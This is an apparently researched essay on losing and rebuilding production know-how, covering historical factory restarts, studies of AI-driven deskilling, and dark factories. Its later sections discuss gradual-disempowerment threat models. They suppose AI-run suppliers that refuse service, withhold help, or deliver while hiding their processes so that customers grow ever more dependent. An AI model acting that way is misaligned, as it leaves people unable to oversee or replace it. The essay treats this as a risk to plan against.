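The fast projects did not have more assured demand than the slow ones. Vogtle's customers had little choice but to buy its electricity, and NASA was eager for plutonium, yet both projects ran late. Hyundai was the fastest, though it started with only two ships on order. But assured demand seems to matter a great deal for keeping know-how after a project is finished. Hyundai kept its know-how because it went on to build hundreds more ships, while Georgia Power did not order a third AP1000.

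Whether a project was finished depended on its ability to survive setbacks. TSMC lost $1.25 billion in Arizona before it made a profit, according to Borecraft, and Oak Ridge's first batch missed its specification, but both projects continued. Vogtle and V.C. Summer had the same design and lost the same contractor to bankruptcy, but only Vogtle's owners were willing and able to keep paying. The four cases in this section all produced something, and a fair sample of attempts to build up know-how would include more failures like V.C. Summer.

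Suppliers help explain the difference in speed. TSMC could buy the same machines for Arizona that it used in Taiwan, and Hyundai could order engines and equipment from firms that already served other shipyards. Vogtle's builders had to wait while a factory learned to make reactor sections. Oak Ridge needed few outside suppliers because it adapted laboratories and reactors that were already running, although it then had to share those facilities.

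### Did the fastest projects learn from current producers?

Hyundai and TSMC were the fastest of the four to reach useful quantities, and both learned from people who were still making the product. The plutonium project at Oak Ridge had no current producer to learn from and took much longer to make a useful quantity to specification. It produced its first 50 grams in about four years, and TSMC took almost as long to start production in Arizona. But 50 grams is only about 1% of what the generator on NASA's latest Mars rover contains, and the first samples failed.

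Projects can also run slowly even with help from experienced people. General Dynamics was already making artillery shells in Pennsylvania, but it failed to make the same shells in Texas because it had chosen different machines. American engineers helped Britain finish the Astute, but they arrived after it was already more than three years late. Vogtle's builders could consult colleagues in China, where construction of four AP1000s had begun in 2009 and 2010. But the Chinese projects were also delayed, and none of those reactors entered service until 2018, so in the early years no one could explain from experience how to finish one.

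Teachers are most useful when they have already made the same product successfully with similar equipment, and when they arrive before the learners have made expensive mistakes. Hyundai and TSMC met both conditions. Teaching may not be the reason they were fast, because a product that somebody still makes usually also has a finished design and working suppliers. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages. But Hyundai's workers had never built a ship of any size, and drawings and bought-in engines alone probably would not have enabled them to produce a supertanker in 27 months.

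Retired workers can supply some of the missing knowledge, as they did for Stinger, but they can't demonstrate a working production line unless someone has kept one. A foreign producer can, if it is still in business and willing to teach. Scott Lithgow stopped building ships in the 1980s, so a newcomer that wanted to learn to build supertankers ten years later would have had to go elsewhere, most likely to Japan or Hyundai.

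## Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Experienced people may get worse at tasks they no longer do themselves, and beginners who hand a task to AI may never learn it. A trade can also run short of skilled people if employers hire fewer beginners. The evidence is strongest for beginners. In several experiments, people who had AI do an unfamiliar task for them learned less from it, but people who used AI as a tutor often learned more. Studies of experienced doctors have had conflicting results, and economists dispute how much AI has reduced entry-level hiring.

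Whether people lose skills when AI does the work affects how easily anyone could rebuild lost production, because Hyundai and TSMC did it quickly with help from people still making the product.

### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

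Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

The main objection is that the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many of the relevant colonoscopies as before. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, though more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted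 for age and sex. But they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, so busy doctors may have hurried.

The study's detection rate with the software on also raises doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. They may have stopped looking carefully, and the software may have missed some of what they no longer noticed. But the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. After adjustment, the difference between the two rates was small enough to be due to chance.

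Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. That would be a change of habit, which a doctor could probably reverse much faster than a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial supports this more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

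| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The results for the experienced doctors make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies measured slightly different things. But the software hadn't helped these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. A few of them also performed very few colonoscopies in the last period.

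When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

### Airline pilots

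In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

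For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach manually in a simulator. Pilots from groups with less regular practice flew less accurately. Long-haul crews, for example, get less practice because they make fewer landings.

Both studies compared pilots or tasks at one time rather than following the same people for years, so they can't show how fast a pilot's skill fades. Pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks, which keep them in some practice. An employer who automates a factory doesn't have to test workers' skills unless a customer or regulator requires it.

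### Beginners who hand over the task

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 software developers. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They all knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. They all then took a quiz without AI.

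The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores within the AI group varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

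| Use of AI | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
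| Kept asking AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The developers who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who kept asking it to find or check errors spent the most time and learned the least, so time spent on a task doesn't guarantee learning if AI does the difficult part. But these groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

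People took the quiz right after the tasks, so it measured how well they began to learn a tool, not whether they later became good at it. The result is somewhat more credible because Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, had no commercial reason to want it.

Later experiments with students found similar effects. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game website. Some used a coding agent, which edits the program directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent built a more accurate site but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then extended their site without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

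Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students on short programming tasks. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for those who could only search the web. When asked about the work afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% against 53%, and two days later 39% against 52%. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less in the first place, not that they forgot faster.

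The same thing can happen outside programming. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students given unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice sessions than students who never had access, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI.

Whether a study finds that AI helps people learn can depend on whether they may use it in the exam. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of people learning to program. On average, AI had no significant effect on exam results. The effect was large and positive in studies that allowed AI in the exam, but close to zero in those that barred it, which are the only ones that show what people could do without AI.

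### Beginners who use AI as a tutor

Some of the newest and largest studies found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that estimate is less certain. Cheating was more common among the students with AI and may explain some of the first gain, about a fifth by the researchers' estimate.

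Most of the students who used AI had it explain things to them, and only 9% simply had it write the essay. Students who used AI got much higher marks on their essays than students who didn't, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without AI.

This comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because the students chose how to use AI. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards one way of using it, and found six. In four, learners did better on later tests when steered towards working with the AI instead of letting it do the work. One of these was the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers led to better exam scores than the unrestricted version. In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference to test scores. Together,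 the six are better evidence that the way people use AI affects how much they learn, and that the differences do not come only from the kind of people who ask questions.

Teachers can use AI tools that make students attempt a problem before they see an answer. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested tools that mostly worked this way with 7,200 students over three semesters. University instructors designed the tools for their own classes, including tutors, practice exams and simulated business clients, and the researchers randomly decided which classes got them first. In exams without AI, students in classes with the tools scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Some of the gain may have come from the extra thought instructors put into their courses, which the trial couldn't separate from the effect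 of the AI itself.

AI can also tutor people well without a teacher's involvement. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, tested 2,383 people on questions like those in an American graduate admission exam. An hour with an AI tutor improved their unaided scores about as much as an hour with an expert human tutor. Compared with no tutoring, the gain was 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27.

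There is a little evidence that AI can also help train medical beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

These results do not contradict the experiments in which AI harmed learning. People learn when they do the difficult part of the work themselves, and AI can either help them with that part or do it for them. Workplace incentives probably favour having AI do it. Contractor and Reyes gave every student the same amount of time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and looking things up. An employer who introduces AI to get more work done is unlikely to let staff spend the time they save on study.

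How much people learn may also depend on the cost of asking for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people improved most without AI and least when its help was cheap, though the differences were small enough that chance could explain them. If that result holds up, the most convenient assistants would also be the worst for learning.

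Beginners may also learn less than experts do from using AI at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Senior lawyers can presumably see why the AI's draft is better than their own.

### Fewer people entering the trade

If AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn the work on the job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied records from the American payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They found that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses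 were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

The age pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know from books more easily than what veterans know from experience, but it does not prove that AI caused the fall. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and when a company stops hiring, its youngest group of workers shrinks first. The economists tried to remove the effect of company-wide troubles by comparing occupations within the same firm, but that doesn't help if a firm had hired too many programmers in particular. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab also reported in 2025 that the overall mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of computer technology. A change confined to young workers in a few occupations could easily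 be too small to show up in that measure, so both findings can be right.

Fewer students are also enrolling in computer science, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects American enrolment data. The cause is disputed, and enrolment figures don't record students' reasons. Students may have been reacting to layoffs that had little to do with AI, or to predictions about AI that turn out to be wrong, but either would have much the same effect on the supply of future programmers.

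A shortage of beginners can take decades to do its full damage. Suppose people in a trade work for 40 years and employers hire nobody for ten. By then the trade has lost only a quarter of its workers, and everyone left has at least ten years' experience, so the work may be going better than ever. If hiring then resumes, 20 years later the trade will have nobody with between 20 and 30 years' experience, the group that would normally train the others and deal with the hardest problems.

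### Factory work

Almost all of this evidence comes from offices, classrooms and clinics, and most of the experiments lasted between an hour and a few months. Comparable studies of machinists, welders or plant operators working with AI are hard to find. None of the results can be turned into a monthly rate of forgetting like those economists estimate for aircraft factories.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that experienced operators in places such as chemical plants and steelworks gradually become inexperienced if they only watch an automatic system. Yet they have to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to watch automated plants had learned by running them manually. Their successors would not have that experience, so early success with automation could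 give a false impression of how well people would cope later. She drew on research into how operators work but did not measure a decline in skill over time.

Factory workers might lose more or less skill than the doctors and students in the studies. The Polish doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves, on some days without AI, whereas staff at an AI-run supplier might never do the equivalent work. But some skills may last, since Casner's pilots kept their hand skills better than their ability to work out what was happening. If factory workers are similar, a machinist might still cut a part well after years of little practice but struggle to work out why a batch had failed.

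Practice could prevent some of this loss of skill, but it costs money and interrupts production. Operators get regular practice when a plant's automation often fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

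## Could people resume production after AI-run suppliers had replaced them?

Nobody has had to take production back from an AI-run supplier, because even the most automated factories of 2026 rely on people to design their products and keep their machines working. Past restarts suggest that people could do it for many products within several years, if they could learn from experienced workers or from AI systems that still ran and cooperated. It would be much harder if the toolmakers and parts suppliers were AI-run too. In every past case, some people somewhere still knew how to make the machines and materials, so there is no precedent for a restart without that knowledge.

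### Influence that rests on being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. People deliberately influence all three when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but the paper argues that it may matter even more that all three need people's work. Companies depend on staff who might leave, and governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers who might refuse to pay or fight, so both have a reason to treat people tolerably well. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, every government might be in that position.

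Firms that keep people in charge of production may lose out to firms that put AI in charge. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software.

If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill before AI can do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A trade could therefore run short of skilled people even if the AI proved disappointing. In the worst case they describe, the economy becomes so focused on serving AI systems that it stops maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, and recovery may be impossible.

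*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models being needed as a source of bargaining power. People have two sources of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them: it needs something they provide, and they can make it worse off if bargaining fails. The first disappears when the AI no longer needs people. In the model, a bargain guarantees people only what they would get if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI.

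This gives know-how a value even when nobody uses it. If people could still make medicines and machine parts, however expensively, they would lose less by refusing a deal with AI-run suppliers and could hold out for better terms. A spare factory might be worth its cost even if it never produced anything, though a model like this can't measure how much it would be worth.

### How far factories run without people in 2026

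A "dark" or "lights-out" factory runs with nobody on the floor. Such factories existed before the current wave of AI. Manufacturing Dive describes a Fanuc plant in Japan that reportedly builds 50 industrial robots a day and runs for a month without much human input. Philips makes razors in the Netherlands with more than 120 robots and fewer than ten quality-assurance workers.

China has some of the most ambitious recent examples. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing runs around the clock without production workers on the floor. According to *'So much to learn from China!'* (2026), it can reportedly make a phone every second. Keeping up that rate all year would produce about 31 million phones, but no factory runs without ever stopping or slowing down.

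武 and 洪 (2026) visited Shenyang Machine Tool at ten at night for *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report on dark factories by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Driverless carts were bringing workpieces to large machining centres, where robot arms loaded them. A worker there used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. The company has converted three workshops in this way and claims a 50% gain in efficiency. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean the machinery while staff control the whole process from a room two kilometres away.

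None of these plants is a fully AI-run supplier. Ansteel's operators have left the floor but still run the plant. At Shenyang, the AI that 武 and 洪 describe monitors for flames and cigarettes, while other smart systems save energy. The cigarette alarm suggests that people still come in fairly often. According to the same report, China has more than 56,000 "smart" factories of the basic grade but only 15 of the top grade, and over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. Those figures include many factories full of workers.

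Robot numbers show a similar pattern. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. But South Korea, which has the highest robot density in the world, had 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, or about one for every eight employees, according to the federation. Germany had one for every 22. Many of these robots only repeat programmed movements, so the figures are weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

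Unattended factories work best when they make huge numbers of the same thing. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, gives the example of a group of machines that makes one part for weeks and can be left alone overnight. A change of product, or a clamp that drifts slightly out of position, can make unattended operation fail. Singh also finds that much of the software meant to predict breakdowns can only display a warning, so someone has to be awake to read it. Siemens, which sells factory software, suggests a "lights-sparse" factory floor for complex or varied products, with unattended operation only in certain areas.

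Automation has thus removed people from the factory floor faster than from the engineering office. If Xiaomi's machines stopped tomorrow, the company would still employ people who know how the machines are supposed to work. Firms could replace such people much faster than they add robots, because they can hand design and management to AI without buying new machines.

### The argument in five steps

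Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole societies and do not trace what would happen to factory know-how in detail. For production, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. AI-run suppliers become cheaper or better, and human producers leave the market.
2. Skilled people retire or change jobs, and nobody trains successors.
3. AI systems redesign the products and processes until no person has ever made the current version.
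4. Toolmakers and lower-tier suppliers become AI-run too, so people can't buy what a human-run factory would need.
5. A restart takes longer than society can go without the product.

Producers have often left a market to cheaper competitors, as American shipyards did when commercial shipbuilding moved to Asia. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people and machines, shows that the speed of such a change can depend on whether the two work in the same firms. If they do, the human share can shrink gradually, which gives customers time to notice. If some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once. It is still conjecture that AI will become cheaper than people at every stage of production, including the varied work and repairs that fully automated "dark factories" do badly.

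The historical cases give the most support to the claim that people would lose their skills after AI-run suppliers replaced them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms that replace their experienced workers may maintain output but lose the ability to recover when something breaks.

There is also some historical evidence that redesigns make old experience less useful. Retired Stinger workers could teach their successors because the missile had changed so little since the 1970s. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version of Lockheed's TriStar carried over to the next. If every redesign had the same effect, only about 17% of a veteran's experience would still apply after five of them. That figure extrapolates from a single change of model, and nobody knows how quickly AI systems would redesign products or how strange the results would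 be. Some redesigns also make a product easier to build, as precision casting would for the F-1 engine. A customer could also ask for designs that people can build, though it would probably have to pay more.

The claim about toolmakers extends a real problem far beyond any past case. General Dynamics needed foreign machines for its Texas shell factory, and restarting F-22 production would have meant requalifying suppliers, but in both cases human-run firms still existed to buy from. Two of the dark factories, Fanuc's and Shenyang Machine Tool's, make robots and machine tools for other factories, which may be a sign of what is coming.

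Losing every tier of suppliers at once would make a restart slower because some of the rebuilding has to happen in order. Suppose a product depends on four tiers and each takes two years to rebuild. The whole job takes two years if all four can start immediately, but eight if each has to wait for machines or materials from the tier below. A real restart would probably fall between these extremes, since people could begin with old machines and use them to make better ones.

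The final claim is the most speculative, and the argument depends on it. It compares how long a restart takes with how long people can manage with stocks, substitutes and rationing. The past cases are evidence only about how long a restart takes. While NNSA was relearning how to make Fogbank, the Navy kept its old warheads. NASA had some old plutonium, and the Army could import TNT. None of these customers ran out of both stocks and substitutes, so the cases don't show what happens to a society that does.

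For most products, the claim is probably false. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which studies how firms turn expertise into AI models, starts from the objection that new technology has always replaced skilled workers and that nobody misses in-house typesetters. A country can wait ten years for a new fighter aircraft, but not ten weeks for insulin or water-treatment chemicals. The claim is therefore worth testing product by product, starting with those that people need continuously and can't store for long.

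### Ten specialties with three experts each

A simple calculation shows how quickly skills can become a problem even when most of the experts are still around. Suppose a product needs ten essential specialties and each has three human experts. Every year, each expert has a 5% chance of leaving, independently of the others, and nobody trains a replacement. The chance that every specialty still has at least one expert after t years is:

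(1 − (1 − 0.95^t)^3)^10

After ten years, each expert has a 60% chance of still being available. The chance that all three experts in a given specialty are gone is about 6.5%. Across ten specialties, the chance that every specialty still has at least one expert is only about half.

| Years without training | Experts left, on average | Chance that every specialty has someone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 of 30 | 89% |
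| 10 | 18 of 30 | 51% |
| 20 | 11 of 30 | 5% |

A manager who counted the experts after ten years would find that 60% remained and might feel fairly safe. After 20 years, a third would remain, but on average two or three specialties would have no experts left.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people leave independently. If the three experts in each specialty always left together, with the same 5% chance a year, the chance of full coverage after ten years would be 0.6%. Group departures may be closer to what happens when a supplier closes. An empty specialty doesn't always prevent a restart, though. Somebody from a related trade might learn the work from records, or the product might be changed so that it no longer needs the specialty.

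Training replacements helps a great deal. If each specialty replaced anyone who left within a year, it would lose all its experts only if all three left in the same year. The chance of that happening in any of the ten specialties over 20 years is about 2.5%. This would require training an average of only three new experts every two years. That number is small because the example is small, but keeping a few people trained will often cost little compared with the production they could rescue. If AI systems make everything, though, it will be difficult to give these people real work to practise on.

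Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this loss of practice with an equation for human capability, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster when H is higher, because learning builds on existing skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, makes it possible to train people who start with almost no skill.

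In the model, skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human ability, and a society that delegated to AI for a decade could need centuries of practice to recover. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the equations and that nobody has observed it. The estimate of centuries is weaker still, because it depends on the speed of learning, and the only value they estimated from data comes from school mathematics scores in 15 countries.

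Under their equation, if AI disappeared and everyone went back to practising, people who had lost all their skill would take a little over four times as long to reach half of full capability as people who had kept a quarter of it. This ratio doesn't depend on the learning speed. But the equation doesn't account for outside teachers like those who helped Hyundai's beginners. The near-permanent loss in the model could happen only if everyone who might have taught the skill had lost it too.

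Park and colleagues also simulate the effect of compulsory practice. When people do 20% of tasks without AI, their capability is 0.31, which is 92% higher than the 0.16 they have with no such rule but still less than a third of full capability. They need to do 40% of tasks themselves to keep about half. That would hardly be practical in a factory, so a small group that practises constantly might preserve more capability than a large one that practises occasionally.

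### Could AI systems preserve the know-how?

An AI system's know-how need not be lost the way a welder's is when he retires. The system's owner can copy it exactly, store the copy for decades and log every setting the factory used. If Y-12 had kept such a log in the 1980s, NNSA's engineers could at least have seen how the old plant cleaned its materials. This is a good reason to expect some restarts to be easier after AI than before it.

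A copy of the supplier's AI model helps only if the people who need it can get it and run it. Running a model takes computing power, energy and maintenance, and useful work may also require local information and special tools, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how companies that use AI agents to write software can become dependent on one particular model and the environment it works in. Manufacturers could become dependent in the same way. A customer that buys parts from an AI-run supplier may have no right to the model that makes them, just as NASA had no right to much of the Saturn V's documentation. The customer would need to secure that right in the contract, then test that the copy can run the plant on hardware the supplier doesn't control.

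Also, if the supplier failed because its model had learnt something wrong, every exact copy of that model would make the same mistake.

People may not be able to understand the records either. A log can contain every temperature for ten years without the reasons those temperatures worked, and it contains only what the sensors measured. Nobody measured the impurity that Fogbank needed, and an AI-run plant could also depend on something unnoticed. Engineers would have a better chance of restarting production if the supplier had to explain each important change when making it, in terms that a competent outsider could test.

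A stored model may also go out of date as materials and suppliers change. *The Capability Transfer* finds that a model could maintain its skills without human experts where results are easy to check, but not for judgements where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Manufacturing involves both kinds of task. A machine can measure a part in seconds, but it may take ten years to confirm that a seal lasts ten years.

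### Could another AI teach people or run the plant?

If one AI-run supplier failed, a different AI might teach people how to do the work. In tests, AI tutors have helped students learn subjects such as mathematics and business, but it is less clear how well an AI could teach someone to feel that a tool is wearing out. It could, however, watch a trainee through a camera and correct each attempt, which nobody could do for the British laser builders over the telephone.

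A customer in a hurry might ask another AI to run the plant under human direction instead of waiting for people to be taught the work. This could restore deliveries quickly, which would be enough for many customers. But the customer would only have changed suppliers, and people would not have resumed production in any meaningful sense. The people directing the AI would also have little real control if none of them could tell a good decision from a bad one.

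Both solutions require an AI that cooperates. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems might well cooperate, since each could go on doing what it is asked while people's influence over the whole economy declines. The knowledge would then be available almost to the end of that decline, but there might be nobody with both the money and a reason to pay for human apprentices. If AI systems did start to withhold help, a second system would be useful only if it was independent of the first, and customers might find it hard to judge its independence in advance.

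### Would older designs or urgency be enough?

People might not need to understand the latest product if they could return to an older, simpler one, which can also require fewer kinds of expert. In the earlier example, a version with five specialties instead of ten would have a 72% chance of full coverage after 10 years and 22% after 20.

Old designs may need parts that are no longer sold, as Raytheon discovered with the Stinger missile's sensor. Whether an old design is good enough depends on the product. An old tractor can still plough a field, but an old fighter may be useless against a new one, and some bacteria now resist the older antibiotics. Earlier designs would probably do for food, clean water and basic tools. This substantially weakens the argument for irreversible dependence, because those are among the products people can least do without. But a country would also have to make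 enough of them, and it may have scrapped most of the factories.

Urgency would also help. It brings money and staff, lets managers work on several problems at once, and gives customers a reason to drop requirements they don't need. NNSA had good Fogbank about a year after it declared an emergency, but American shell production was still far below its goal after four years of war in Ukraine. An emergency can also do little to shorten the years shipyard workers need to become fully skilled. If many AI-run suppliers failed at once, the restarts would compete for the same few experienced engineers.

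People might act well before any emergency. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only the reactions that make matters worse. He argues that people who see their position weakening will organise and resist, and that the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the change.

That seems likely for closures and job losses, which people notice immediately. It is less likely for know-how, because customers can keep receiving good products for years after the last expert has left. Jedlička also discusses beliefs that come true because people act on them, such as a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads customers to withdraw their money. The same could happen to a trade. If young people believe that AI will soon do all the machining, they won't train as machinists, and customers will then have to buy from the AI whether or not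 it is better. Public reaction could therefore speed up the loss of skills as well as slow it down.

### Failure, refusal and taking work back by choice

How hard a restart would be also depends on why people need it.

An AI-run supplier might fail because its owner goes bankrupt, a cyberattack disables it, or a fault ruins its output. Nobody would be trying to prevent a restart, and the machines might still be in good condition. The best protection would therefore be a working copy of the model, a second supplier that uses a different one, and enough stock to last until either is ready. But there would be little warning. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, notes that organisations often expect their old abilities to return once they remove a system. They may instead lack skilled staff, and the people who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement.

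Refusal is different because the know-how still exists and somebody is withholding it. This could be the AI itself or, as in an ordinary trade dispute, the company or government that controls it. A backup wouldn't help if the same party could switch it off, and a second AI might refuse for the same reasons. However, the customer could negotiate, which is impossible with a broken machine. As the bargaining model implies, it would be in a stronger position if it could make even a poor version of the product on its own. A supplier could also refuse only in part, by delivering on time but not explaining its process. The customer would then have little reason to complain, but would become more dependent every year.

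A deliberate decision to take work back would be the easiest of the three. The customer could choose the date, and the AI-run plant could keep producing while people learned from it, as TSMC's American recruits learned from working plants in Taiwan. They could take over one stage at a time and hand it back if quality fell. It would be best to start early, while most of the human experts were still available to help teach.

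The main obstacle would be cost, because for years the customer would pay for two workforces, one of them made up of beginners, while its competitors went on buying from the AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates and using some of it to subsidise human work in key sectors, or limiting how much AI systems may do on their own in certain fields. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule gives up, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that applies it alone may fall behind the others. This objection is much weaker against keeping a small, practised team for each of a few essential products than against keeping people in charge of all production, because the small teams would add little to the price of other products.
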